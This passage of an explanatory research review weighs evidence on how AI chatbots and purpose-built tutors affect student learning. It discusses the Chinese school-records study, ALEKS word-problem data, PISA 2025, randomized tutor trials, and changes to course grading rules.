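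The results also depend on what the comparison group did. At Middlebury, students without AI searched the web and read, which AI could speed up. In the fraction experiments, they solved problems and saw the correct solution after each mistake, which is close to the best way to practice.

None of these explanations accounts for every result. The one that fits best is that AI does harm when people let it do the work they will later be tested on, and may help when it explains something they still have to use themselves. But researchers developed this explanation largely after seeing the results, and few have tested it directly.

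### How much good evidence there is

Experiments like these are a small part of the research on AI in education. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, reports that a Stanford review of research on AI in schools found credible causal evidence in only about 20 of more than 800 studies. Many of the others addressed different questions, such as what teachers think of AI, which a survey can answer. But anyone who cites "hundreds of studies" as proof that AI improves or damages learning is probably counting studies that can't show either. Riley attributes the shortage of causal evidence partly to the difficulty of observing how children use AI at home and linking that use to their test results.

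One of the most influential papers on the subject proved unreliable and was retracted. In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 studies, reporting that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 on a scale similar to standard deviations, which would lift a student from the middle of the class to above about 80% of it. According to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026), people had accessed the paper almost 400,000 times within a month. Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) counts more than 500 citations by other researchers.

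The journal retracted it in May 2026, citing only "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" and saying that the authors hadn't responded. Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic, whose criticism largely prompted the retraction, had found that the paper's own chart of the individual studies implied an average effect nearer 0.5 than 0.867, according to Plagiarism Today. They also found that Wang and Fan had included a study that another journal had already retracted, mislabelled several others and failed to weight the studies properly. Many of the studies didn't account for other differences between students who used ChatGPT and students who didn't.

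Correcting the calculations would not have made the result reliable. Ilkka Tuomi, another critic, told 404 Media that studies done within weeks of ChatGPT's release were unlikely to be good, since a decent study usually takes months to set up. Averaging 51 weak studies makes the answer look more precise without making it more accurate. The retraction removes what many people took to be the best evidence that ChatGPT produces large learning gains, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT harms learning.

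Claims of harm can also rest on doubtful research. In April 2026, the journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* published a paper by Sarah Baldeo on 1,923 adults who did work-like tasks with AI. Researchers at the University of Bern found results that appeared "mathematically impossible" and a bar chart whose bars didn't match their labels, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI*. Other critics found a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. The title of Baldeo's paper mentions cognitive harm, but the study measured people's confidence and reliance on AI.

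Baldeo says that the chart was a rendering error and has supplied a different reference. She has also given the journal proof of ethics approval, which the published paper had not mentioned. She describes the study as exploratory and says it doesn't claim that AI causes cognitive decline. Even if the journal's investigation clears the paper, the paper would not be evidence about independent skill, because the study didn't measure it.

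### From one session to a school career

Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI, and say they don't know whether the loss lasts for hours or days. People who skipped a fraction problem because they had just lost their assistant might have solved it the next morning, or the habit of giving up might grow stronger with every homework assignment. In Kosmyna and colleagues' essay experiment, most ChatGPT users learned to remember their own sentences once they knew they would be asked, so people can adapt quickly when they have a reason to.

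The control groups can't show the effects of years of AI use either, because many of their members used AI in everyday life. More than 80% of Middlebury students did at the time of the experiment, and Shen and Tamkin recruited only developers who had tried AI coding tools. These experiments compare one session with AI to one session without it, so if two years of chatbot use had already weakened everyone's skills, both groups would have started out equally weak and the experiment would not have detected it.

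The loss from one session also can't be multiplied by the number of sessions to estimate the loss over a school year. Suppose pupils with GPT Base lost 0.19 SD on every topic. If the topics were unrelated, they would do worse by a similar amount on an exam covering the whole year, because the same loss would apply to each part. But maths topics build on each other, and a pupil who never learned to multiply out brackets will struggle with quadratic equations, so the loss could grow from one term to the next. It could also shrink if a bad mark persuaded pupils to stop copying, or if they revised without AI before the exam.

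In ordinary life, students also decide how long to study. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result concerns learning in a fixed amount of time and doesn't imply that widespread AI use will raise learning overall. Suppose a student learns 10% more per minute with AI but stops after 45 minutes instead of an hour. She learns about 18% less than she would have without it. To find out how often that happens, researchers have to follow students through months of ordinary homework and exams. Riley reports that Strömberg, Lei and Wu did this with about 27,000 pupils in China.

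## What school and platform records show over months and years

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. The pupils chose their own AI tools, mostly general-purpose Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and got no instructions on how to use them. The share who used AI rose from almost zero in 2022 to about 80% by June 2025.

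Teachers in the county set closed-book exams every month in seven to nine subjects. Pupils did weekly homework on a digital platform, which logged when they opened and submitted each assignment. The researchers could therefore see how the same pupils' homework and exam results changed after they began using AI.

### Comparing pupils who started in different months

In late June 2025, the local education bureau asked pupils when they had first used AI. Pupils had started in different months, so Strömberg and colleagues could use a staggered difference-in-differences method.

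For pupils who started using AI in March 2024, the baseline is their exam average in February, the last month before they used it. If, for example, that average fell from 100 in February to 81 in October, while the average among pupils who never took up AI rose from 100 to 101, the estimated effect after seven months would be a loss of 20, made up of the 19 the AI users lost and the 1 they would probably have gained. The researchers repeated this calculation for every starting month and every later month, then averaged the results by how long pupils had been using AI.

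The researchers compared new users only with pupils who never used AI. Pupils who had started a few months earlier might still have had falling scores, which would have made the new users' losses look too small by comparison.

| | 6–10 months after starting | Average over all months after starting |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% | +11% |
| Time per homework assignment | −19 minutes | −12 minutes |
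| Monthly exam scores | −20% | −13% |

The percentages are shares of the average score among pupils not yet using AI. If that average is 60 marks out of 100, a 20% loss is 12 marks. Homework time fell from 64 minutes to about 45.

The Chinese pupils' exam scores fell gradually for about six months and then levelled off. In the Turkish experiment, pupils with GPT Base did worse within a single session. Strömberg and colleagues think the effect was faster in Turkey because the chatbot there already had the homework questions, whereas the Chinese pupils had to work out for themselves how to get their homework done with AI. Gaps in pupils' knowledge may also have built up from month to month.

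Strömberg and colleagues report losses on the two entrance exams that decide which high school or college a pupil can attend. Among pupils who had started using AI at least two years earlier, the losses were 24% on the high-school exam (Zhongkao) and 18% on the college exam (Gaokao). Across all AI users, the average loss was 7% on each exam. The researchers expected entrance-exam scores to fall more slowly, because these exams cover several years of material and a pupil who took up AI in January 2025 had learned most of it without AI.

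The 18% and 24% figures are less certain than the monthly results. AI use stayed low throughout 2023, so few pupils had two years of it by June 2025, and those who did may not be typical. Among AI users, those in the top third for previous exam scores started two to three months earlier on average than those in the bottom third. The researchers also had to compare an entrance exam with an earlier monthly exam, and could not check whether the two groups had been following the same trend.

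### The pupils who finished early

Pupils without AI rarely finished a homework assignment in under 50 minutes, so Strömberg and colleagues counted AI users who did as outsourcing their homework. By this measure, 81% of pupils who had used AI for more than five months were outsourcing. Half of these longer-term users took less than 45 minutes, which the researchers call full outsourcing.

The fast pupils scored about as high on homework as Chinese chatbots do on similar questions, but they scored very low on exams. If they had been fast because a chatbot helped them understand the work, they should have done better on the exams.

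AI users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes on homework did about as well in exams as pupils without AI who spent the same time. Some of these AI users may not have used it for homework, but including them would not necessarily hide a loss among those who did. For example, if half the group did not use AI for homework and averaged 100 in exams, and the whole group also averaged 100, then the half that did use it must have averaged 100 too. The group's higher homework scores suggest that at least some of them were using AI for homework.

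These pupils had been close to average before they took up AI, so they were not simply the strongest pupils, though they may have been more motivated or had stricter parents. Strömberg and colleagues accept that making the fast pupils sit at their desks for an hour might not restore their learning. The pupils who kept their homework time didn't gain in exams either, so there is no sign in the study that AI made an hour of homework more productive.

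The researchers estimate that AI users saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5% to 6% of the time they spent in class and on homework. If every hour of study taught pupils the same amount, losing so little would be unlikely to lower exam scores by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that an hour of homework may teach more than an hour of other study, because pupils have to recall and use what they have learned. Pupils who stop practising may also learn less from the next lesson, and those who use AI for weekend homework probably use it for smaller weekday tasks as well.

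Outsourced homework alone does not easily explain the results by subject. About 66% of pupils reported using AI for mathematics and 55% for English, compared with 30% to 40% for other subjects. Yet losses were largest in social sciences such as politics and geography, at 27% on average, compared with 22% in science and mathematics, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. If the losses in politics fell only on pupils who used AI for their politics homework, those pupils would have had to lose more than half their marks. Either pupils left subjects out in the survey, or the losses had a broader cause, such as a general loss of effort.

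Heavier users had larger losses in their scores. Pupils who reported less than an hour of AI use a week scored 5% lower after six to ten months, while those who reported five hours or more scored 30% lower. The loss was 24% in lower secondary school and 17% in upper secondary school, where, according to teachers, pupils had more supervised work. Boys lost slightly more than girls (21.6% against 18.4%), mainly because they used AI for longer.

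Pupils who had been in the top third lost 24%, compared with 16% for the bottom third. Part of that gap arises because the researchers measured every loss against the same average score, and high scorers have more marks to lose. But it also makes sense that pupils who used to learn the most from their homework would lose the most by using AI. At Middlebury, where AI helped on average, the weakest students gained least. Strong students may be better at learning from a chatbot, but evidently they can still use one to avoid work.

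### How well the Chinese result stands up

Pupils had to recall when they first used AI, in some cases years later. Teachers told them to look up the registration date in their apps, but nobody checked whether they did. Strömberg and colleagues reply that if pupils had given dates too late, their scores would have started falling before the reported month, and the scores did not. Dates given too early would make the loss appear to build up more slowly but would not change its eventual size.

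The earliest reported start dates are still hard to accept. Some pupils said they had started in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and ten months before Doubao came out. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that these pupils' exam scores were already down by roughly a quarter in early 2023. A few may have found an earlier text generator, but it is hard to see how that could have lowered their scores so much so quickly. Most pupils started much later, so the main result doesn't depend on this group.

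The early dates matter more for one of the study's more hopeful findings, that the loss after five months of AI use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025. The researchers found a similar decline when they followed only the pupils who had started in October 2022, so a change in who was using AI does not explain it. They suggest that pupils or teachers were adapting. But if the earliest losses had some cause other than AI, the improvement since then may be smaller than it looks.

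Pupils also chose whether to use AI. Before they started, the users' exam scores were within about 0.2% of the comparison group's and followed the same trend, so there is little sign that they were already weaker or getting worse. The two groups were also similar in family income, sex and most other recorded characteristics. The largest difference was that AI users' parents were slightly more likely to have knowledge-intensive jobs. Some pupils may have hidden their AI use from a survey that reached them through their teachers. That would make the estimated loss too small, but few pupils who denied using AI had the short homework times that would suggest they had used it.

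A pupil's life could also change just as she starts using AI. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, the economist Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of a child whose parents migrate for work, as many do in parts of China. She might turn to a chatbot for help and fall behind because her parents are away. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils without AI saw their scores fall by more than 20% over six months. Such falls were rare even in 2022 and 2023, when most pupils didn't use AI and any family crisis would have affected their scores too. Demombynes agrees that such crises cannot explain the whole loss, but thinks they could explain a small part of it.

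The researchers also checked whether teachers had set easier exams for struggling classes, which would hide some of the loss. On exams shared by every school in the county, AI users scored about 23% lower, close to the main result. Pupils without AI did no worse in classes where more pupils used it.

The size of the effect is the hardest thing to believe. A fall of 20% in the monthly exam average is 1.4 SD, enough to take a pupil from the middle of the class to below about 92% of it. Demombynes calls this extraordinarily large by the standards of education research and compares it with a gain of 0.31 SD in a study of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

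Strömberg and colleagues reply that averaging across subjects inflates the figure. A pupil who is strong in mathematics may be weak in English, and an average smooths out such differences, so pupils' averages are closer together than their marks in any one subject. The same loss is then larger in relation to the spread:

| | Loss | SD of scores | Loss in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all subjects | 20% | 14.7% | 1.4 |
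| Mathematics | 22% | 26.2% | 0.84 |

The researchers also point out that the Turkish experiment found a similar percentage loss, 17%. But in standard deviations, the Turkish loss was 0.19, less than a quarter of the 0.84 in Chinese mathematics, because scores were spread differently on the two exams.

The 1.4 SD may even be an understatement, because the gaps between pupils widened as AI users fell behind, which inflated the 14.7% spread. In September 2022, the SD of exam averages was only about 11% among the pupils whose records go back that far, and a 20% fall would be about 1.8 SD on that basis. The design gives good reason to think that AI lowered these pupils' exam scores, but it would be unwise to assume that pupils elsewhere lose as much until researchers find a similar loss in another place.

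### Word problems and graphs on ALEKS

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* draws on 3.2 million records of students learning a topic between 2015 and 2025 on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that American students use from fifth grade to college. Sina Rismanchian, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, worked on the paper with four employees of McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

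The researchers had no record of who used AI, so they compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which students have to complete by moving points and lines on the screen in ALEKS. A chatbot could describe the right graph, but the student would still have to draw it. The comparison works like difference-in-differences, with types of problem in place of groups of students. If students had become weaker at mathematics or spent less time on homework in general, the change should have appeared in both types of problem.

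By autumn 2025, the time students spent on word problems had changed as follows, relative to graphing problems:

| Students | Change since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|
| Fifth grade | no detectable change |
| Middle school | −9% |
| High school | −31% |
| College | −27% |

FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that the average time older students spent on a word problem fell from about four minutes to less than three. Rismanchian and his co-authors suspect that some students pulled the average down by spending only seconds on a problem. Before ChatGPT, high school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graphing problems. Allowing for that trend increases the estimated falls to 37% for high school students and 36% for college students.

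The researchers used college placement tests to check whether students had simply become more efficient. More than 400 American colleges use an ALEKS test to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take it at home and others in a supervised testing centre. After ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell by about 12% relative to graphing problems when students took the test at home, but did not change when they were supervised. If students had learned to solve word problems faster themselves, their times should have fallen in both settings.

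Students can practise on ALEKS and then retake the placement test. The software normally chooses questions according to how well a student is doing, so the researchers measured what students had retained using extra questions assigned at random. Among supervised students, the odds of answering word problems correctly fell by 25% relative to graphing problems.

FutureEd reports that correct answers fell from about 80% to about 60% and describes this as a fall of roughly 25% in the odds, but those are very different changes. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so a student who gets 80% right has odds of 4 to 1. At 60%, the odds are 1.5 to 1, a fall of more than 60%. A 25% fall takes the odds from 4 to 1 down to 3 to 1, or from 80% correct to 75%. The 80% and 60% figures may come from the paper's chart of yearly averages, but its main estimate implies a loss nearer 5 percentage points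 than 20.

Even that loss is uncertain. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers, and its margin of error runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds of a correct answer. For students who used to get 80% right, the new figure could be from about 69% to almost 80%.

Among unsupervised students, the odds of answering a word problem correctly rose by 85%. A decline in teaching or in students' ability could not easily make students worse at word problems in a testing centre and better at home. AI help during the test explains the improvement at home very well.

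Students may also have become worse readers, which could explain part of the loss in the testing centre. In international tests of 15-year-olds, reading scores have fallen sharply, and the share of pupils who read quickly but inaccurately nearly doubled to 9% between 2018 and 2025, according to the OECD. Poorer reading could lower scores on word problems, which need more careful reading than graphing problems, even if nobody used AI to practise. However, the gap between the two types of problem showed no clear trend in supervised tests from 2020 until ChatGPT's release, which is evidence against blaming a decline in reading that began years earlier.

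The researchers also cannot show that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who did badly later, because the figures for practice time and placement tests come from different groups of students. The records give strong evidence that students used AI on word problems, but weaker evidence that this lowered their marks later.

### PISA 2025

In 2025, more than 760,000 15-year-olds in 91 countries and economies took the PISA tests in science, mathematics and reading, and answered questions about AI. PISA covers far more pupils than either of the other data sets, but it measures each pupil only once. In OECD countries, 14% of pupils said they never or almost never used AI for schoolwork, and 46% said they used it at least weekly "to help me learn".

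The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* found that pupils who did not use AI for particular tasks, such as drafting text, summarising readings or researching a new topic, generally scored higher in science than pupils who did. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* reports that, after adjustment for family background, pupils who never or almost never drafted written assignments with AI averaged 509 points, while those who did so daily or almost daily averaged 481. The 28-point gap is about 0.3 SD, which The Star equates to roughly a year and a half of teaching.

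Drafting essays with AI may not explain the year-and-a-half gap in science scores, because a pupil who has AI write a history essay isn't skipping science practice. Heavy users may also have AI do their science homework, or pupils who already find school difficult may be more likely to have AI write for them.

The pattern was different for pupils who used AI "to help me learn". After adjusting for family background, the OECD found that weekly users scored about the same as non-users, although The Star reports that weekly users did better than everyone else. Daily users scored lower than non-users, but so did pupils who used AI twice a month or less.

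If AI damaged learning a little more with each use, those occasional users should have scored higher than weekly users, but they did not. For summarising and research, too, pupils who used AI between once a month and twice a week outscored those who used it once or twice a year. Something about the pupils, or how they use AI, must explain part of the pattern.

Neither family wealth nor a lack of interest in learning seems to be the explanation. Frequent users tended to come from richer families than pupils who never used AI, and daily users reported the most curiosity. The OECD warns that its results "do not necessarily imply a negative impact" and may reflect who uses AI and how.

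PISA also asked pupils about seeking help, which bears on whether chatbots replace teachers and classmates. Pupils who occasionally used AI for tasks such as summarising and drafting reported seeking less help than non-users, and generally less than weekly and daily users. Pupils who used AI at least weekly "to help me learn" reported seeking more help than non-users. These pupils still seem to ask for help, although some may have been thinking of a chatbot when they answered.

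Six in ten pupils said their lessons had included judging the quality of information from AI. The Star reports that, among daily AI users, those whose lessons regularly included this scored 13 points higher than those whose lessons did not. Such lessons may help pupils learn from AI, but pupils from richer families were also more likely to have them. Across all pupils, the OECD found no link between the lessons and science scores after adjusting for the background of pupils and their schools.

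Differences between countries are no easier to interpret. Almost 40% of pupils in Japan never or almost never used AI for schoolwork, and Estonian pupils also used it relatively little. Pupils in Singapore and Korea used it more. All four places are among the highest-scoring in the world. Scores in OECD countries have fallen since 2015, but the decline began well before chatbots.

Pupils in OECD countries also spent about 10 minutes less on homework each day than in 2022, down 11% to around 1.4 hours. Chatbots may have helped them finish sooner, or teachers may have set less work. Most of the fall occurred because a smaller share of pupils spent more than two hours a day on homework. Pupils who did that much already scored lower than those who did somewhat less, perhaps because struggling pupils take longer. The OECD's figures therefore do not show that the drop in homework time harmed anyone.

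### How much practice students lost

Chinese pupils who took up AI finished their homework about 30% faster, and American high school and college students cut their time on word problems by about as much. In the ALEKS records, the time saving disappeared under supervision. In the Chinese records, exam losses were small among AI users who kept working for as long as before. Together, these results suggest that lost practice explains the harm better than any direct effect of reading a chatbot's answers. PISA adds little to the case because it doesn't show how pupils' scores changed after they took up AI.

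The data sets differ on which ages are most at risk. ALEKS shows little change in middle school, whereas in China the younger pupils lost most. Supervision could explain both results, since American middle-school pupils may do more of their mathematics with a teacher or parent nearby, and in China the older pupils had more supervised work. If so, a pupil's age would matter less than how often she works alone with access to a chatbot.

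The size of the harm is much less certain than its direction. The fall in the odds on ALEKS is equivalent to about 0.16 SD, averaged over students who did and didn't use AI. If half of them had outsourced their practice and the others had lost nothing, the loss for those who outsourced would be about 0.3 SD. That is well under half the Chinese loss in mathematics, though the Chinese pupils could also have fallen behind in class over the months.

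Schools may be slow to notice losses of either size. In the Chinese county, AI had lowered the overall exam average by only 3.4% by June 2024, because few pupils were using it. A year later, it had lowered the average by 9.9%. A teacher usually sees a pupil's marks in one subject, where a drop of 20% over six months is large but not unusual. Homework marks can also be misleading. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with the highest scores did worst in the exams.

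## Whether tutor design and course rules change the result

In the Chinese county, AI users who still spent about an hour on their homework did about as well in exams as pupils without AI. This fits the popular view that harm comes from how students use AI rather than from AI itself. Babaei-Balderlou and Shakya (2026) take this view in *We’re economists who designed a chatbot to help our students reason*, after testing their own tutor. They think the effect may depend less on the technology than on how a course incorporates it.

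The view that harm depends on how students use a tutor can't be refuted if its supporters apply it only after seeing the results, because they can blame any loss on bad use. To test it, researchers have to give similar students the same model under different rules. Bastani and colleagues did this with GPT-4, and pupils who used the version that gave hints did no better or worse in the exam than pupils without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* treats that result as a sign, but not proof, that design can prevent the harm.

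Tutor design and course rules also affect how students use AI. Copying is easy when a chatbot returns a full solution to a one-word message, and students have more reason to copy when homework counts for half the course marks.

### Limits on what a tutor gives away

Most course tutors are ordinary language models with added limits. According to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), developers set these limits mostly through plain-language instructions, whereas older tutoring software followed an explicit model of how to teach.

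Some tutors are designed to limit the answers they give. *Tutor, Not Solver* (2026) describes CodeAid, a programming assistant that explains concepts, outlines a program's steps in something close to English, and marks errors in a student's code, but doesn't reveal a complete solution.

Other tutors require students to try a problem before getting help. Tutor Kai, also for programming, gives feedback only after students have run their own code. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial by Kim and colleagues on a mathematics platform where the AI would tutor students on a problem only after they had attempted it. Students can satisfy a rule like this without making a real attempt, for example by typing "7" and waiting for help.

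Teachers can also supply the solutions and the course material. For *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 instructors who had built AI tools for their own courses. One used to hand out a PDF of quiz solutions and now gives students a chatbot that discusses the solutions by asking questions. Another wrote two to three pages of instructions for a chatbot, partly to stop it from using terms and symbols that weren't in the course.

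A correct answer can confuse a beginner if it uses notation that differs from the course's. One instructor taught students to calculate how long a satellite is likely to keep working. If that type of satellite runs for an average of ten years between failures, a student can divide the time by 10 or multiply it by a failure rate of 0.1 a year. Students who looked the method up on Google or ChatGPT sometimes found the version they hadn't learned and didn't see that the two were the same.

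Limiting a tutor to the course material may also send students back to that material. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes CourseChat, a tutor for business students that is meant to have them make an attempt, get limited help, check the explanation, and then return to the assigned reading. If this works, students would use the tutor alongside the reading instead of in place of it.

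Chatbots don't always follow written instructions. One instructor whom Li and colleagues interviewed rewrote his prompt several times, but the chatbot kept answering a case study's discussion questions, and he gave up on it. Limits that chatbots do follow can get in students' way. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), Eastwood, Denny and colleagues randomly assigned 132 introductory programming students to one of four AI assistants. Students gave the lowest ratings to the one that combined Socratic questioning with full knowledge of their task, and said it gave them less support in finishing. Students' ratings are a poor measure of learning, as the Turkish pupils showed, but students may stop using a tutor they dislike, and then it can't help them learn.

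### The chatbot in the other tab

A student who is tired of hints can open ChatGPT in another browser tab, and no setting in the course tutor can prevent it. One professor told Li and colleagues that for weekly assignments, "students just use their own AI tools", which were already good enough. The same professor's students used a tutor heavily for practice exams. The difference makes sense, because a finished answer earns marks on an assignment but is no use on a practice exam.

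Another professor found by about the fifth week that students were using his chatbot only to solve the quizzes. He instructed the chatbot never to give the answers, and usage fell a little. Some of those students may have asked their questions elsewhere.

Nobody has a good count of how many students do this. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* cites a survey by Wang and colleagues in which 54% of STEM college students used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. The second group has an obvious reason to avoid a tutor that withholds answers, though the same student may well want an explanation at one time and just an answer when a deadline is close.

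### Trials of purpose-built tutors

The best-known result in favour of AI tutors comes from a physics course for life-science students at Harvard. The Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes how Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues tested a tutor they had built. They wrote and refined detailed prompts for each lesson in advance so that students would not just get ChatGPT's default behaviour.

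The experiment ran in autumn 2023 with 194 students in two groups. In the first week, one group went to an active-learning class, where students learn together under an instructor's guidance, while the other took a parallel lesson with the AI tutor at home. The groups swapped the following week. Students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. In the preliminary analysis, students gained about twice as much from the AI lesson as from the class, which implies an average starting score of around 2.8.

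Every student tried both kinds of lesson, so a difference in ability between the groups can't easily explain the result. The comparison was also demanding, because active learning usually beats ordinary lectures. But the experiment covered only two lessons, and Oreopoulos and Low note that students were tested immediately afterwards, so the results don't show what they still knew at the end of the course. The tutor also taught new material from the beginning, whereas a chatbot that helps with homework on something a teacher has already explained can do the practice for the student. Kestin himself thinks AI tutors should prepare students for class, not replace it.

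A good AI tutor may need less preparation than Harvard's. *StudentBench* (2026) compared human tutors with AI tutors that used just two prompts, one to plan the lesson and one for the live session. Students preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, gained about as much from either kind of tutor, to within roughly 4 percentage points. The researchers excluded sessions in which students made little effort or often switched tabs, which is fair for comparing tutors but leaves out the students most likely to go looking for answers.

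*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of an AI tutor. In March 2026, the researchers randomly assigned more than 6,000 American middle-school pupils to practise mathematics on the same platform with or without the tutor. Both versions had videos, feedback and worked solutions. Some pupils, also chosen at random, had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. The researchers reasoned that this rule would make copying pointless, since a pupil who copied one answer would still have to solve the next question.

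Pupils with the AI tutor worked more slowly and finished about one fewer question in the first exercise, but they were more accurate and needed fewer attempts to recover from a mistake. A week later, among pupils who had to answer three questions in a row correctly, those with the tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on a question of the type they had practised first. They did no better on the equivalent question from a topic they hadn't practised. The gain on the practised type was about as large as the benefit of practising at all, but the evidence for it was marginal. The three-in-a-row rule produced no clear gain by itself.

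In the largest of these trials, *Putting AI to the Test*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 8,647 primary-school pupils in 315 classes in rural China to AI-driven software that adapted to each pupil, to similar software that didn't adapt, or to activities without learning software. The adaptive software did not significantly improve achievement, and the trial was large enough to rule out anything more than a trivial benefit.

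The trial didn't test a chatbot, although its title may suggest a verdict on AI tutors. Its registration, *Adaptive versus Non-adaptive EdTech* (Loyalka, 2021), shows that pupils used the mathematics software from April to June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The trial is better evidence against the idea that matching exercises to a pupil's level is enough to raise achievement. Matching may help when it gets students to work longer. In a University of Pennsylvania study of a Python course, students whose AI tutor personalised their problems practised for about an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less for the others, according to The Hechinger Report.

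### Instructors at 19 universities

Kestin's tutor and the rural Chinese software came from researchers, but in a trial published in November 2026, Li and colleagues let instructors decide what to build. The instructors taught applied STEM subjects such as statistics, optimisation and data analysis, and each wrote a proposal for using AI in a class. Li's team then randomly assigned classes to introduce their AI at once or wait at least a term. About 7,200 students took part between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

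Instructors built tools such as Socratic coaches, practice-exam generators, and simulated clients who questioned students' choices. Most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they could get the answer. In five classes, students learned to check and correct AI's work. In PISA, this activity had no overall link with science scores.

The researchers used difference-in-differences, with each instructor's earlier terms of the same course as the baseline. They counted only supervised exams in which students could not use AI. The instructors' tools raised exam scores by 0.32 SD in the analysis of individual students and by 0.26 SD in the analysis of class averages. The margins of error around these estimates run from almost zero to more than 0.5 SD.

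This is the strongest evidence that AI can improve independent skill over a whole term, but the effect may well be smaller elsewhere. The exam results come from 4,768 of the 7,200 students. The researchers excluded ten classes from that analysis because their exams didn't reliably keep AI out. This rule is sensible, since AI help would inflate the scores, but the researchers added it after the trial had begun. The instructors had also volunteered, and reluctant lecturers who are required to build chatbots may build worse ones.

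It is also unclear how much of the gain required AI. When students said what they liked, 49% mentioned practice and exam preparation, and some instructors had built tools that generated new questions from old exam topics. A lecturer could write 200 practice questions by hand, but few have the time, so AI may still have produced the gain by giving students more to practice with. The trial was too small to show which designs worked best.

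The results also aren't a pure comparison of AI with no AI, because students in both groups still had their own chatbots. The researchers required instructors to add something beyond the AI that students already used, so simply permitting ChatGPT did not qualify. Li and colleagues contrast their result with several negative ones, including a university trial by Jing Liu and colleagues of a tutor built into courses. They attribute the difference to instructors' knowledge of their own classes, which is plausible, but their trial had no group with a centrally designed tutor for comparison.

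Six of the 25 instructors discussed whether students' use of human help had changed. One reported significantly fewer office-hour visits and emails about course logistics. Another was unsure whether the change was good, since it saved time but reduced contact between instructors and students. A third had heard from his teaching assistants that visits were about the same as before, and thought that students in elective courses rarely had many questions anyway. The interviewers' main questions weren't about office hours, so it is hard to interpret the fact that the other 19 didn't mention the subject.

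If visits did fall in some of these classes, that would be displacement without over-reliance, because exam scores rose on average. One student was glad not to have gone to office hours for "every single minuscule question". Another found it "very weird" to study with AI instead of forming a study group. When students stop asking instructors questions, instructors can still learn some of where students are going wrong from their conversations with the AI, as four of the 25 did.

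### Group study, an AI tutor, or both

Babaei-Balderlou and Shakya's study bears directly on whether an AI tutor and classmates are complements. It involved 140 undergraduates taking macroeconomics at the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse in spring 2025. The course had four sections, which used the same materials and exams. After the first exam, the researchers randomly assigned each section a different way of studying: alone, in groups, alone with an AI tutor called Macro Buddy, or in groups with Macro Buddy.

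Macro Buddy had no internet access and relied on lecture transcripts, slides and homework questions from the course. If a student asked why lower prices might increase spending, it might respond with a question about what happens to people's purchasing power when prices fall.

Students took every exam in person and without notes. Average scores fell in all four sections on the second exam. On the third, the section that combined group work with Macro Buddy scored highest. Students who worked alone with Macro Buddy also did better than those who worked alone without it, while group work without the tutor brought a smaller improvement.

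The tutor and classmates are complements if one makes the other more useful, and the highest score for the combination isn't enough to show that. Suppose students working alone average 70, students in groups 72, and students with the tutor 75. If the two benefits simply add up, students with both should average 77, so only a score above 77 would suggest that the tutor and classmates are complements. Babaei-Balderlou and Shakya's article gives the order of the averages but not their values, so readers can't make this comparison.

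A bigger problem is that each way of studying had only one section. If the combined section met at a better hour or attracted keener students, that could explain its lead. With only four sections, random assignment can't balance such differences. The experiment shows that students can use an AI tutor and talk to classmates in the same course. But the researchers had to organise the groups, and students left to themselves might have kept using the tutor and skipped meeting their classmates.

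### Changing the marks instead of the chatbot

Virginia Tech's data structures course, where forum posts and office-hour visits had fallen so sharply, tried new course rules in autumn 2025. Ellis and colleagues describe the changes:

| | Before | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI help with assignments | not permitted | permitted, with attribution |
| Programming assignments | 45% of the grade | 25% of the grade |
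| Supervised assessments | 35% of the grade | 55% of the grade |
| Format | four quizzes | two tests, each with a retake a week later |

Attribution required students to include a statement in each code file, either declaring that they had used no help or naming the tool, the parts they had used it for and the purpose. They also accepted responsibility for being able to do the work unaided. Early in the term, instructors gave a 30-minute lesson on how language models work and how using them can affect learning. Three times during the term, students wrote about how they had solved a recent assignment.

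Under the new weights, students gain less by having AI do their assignments. A student who gets full marks on assignments this way but only 40% on supervised tests would get 47 of the 80 points available for those two parts, down from 59 under the old weights. She can still hand in AI's work, but she now has to learn the material to get a good grade.

Many test questions drew on code from the assignments, so students who had worked through an assignment had an advantage. Because the tests were multiple choice, they could show whether a student understood a program but not whether she could write one from scratch.

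Ellis and colleagues found that going through marked tests in office hours got students to attend and seemed to help them get to know the staff. After the first test, some students realised they needed to take the assignments more seriously, and the retake gave them a chance to act on it.

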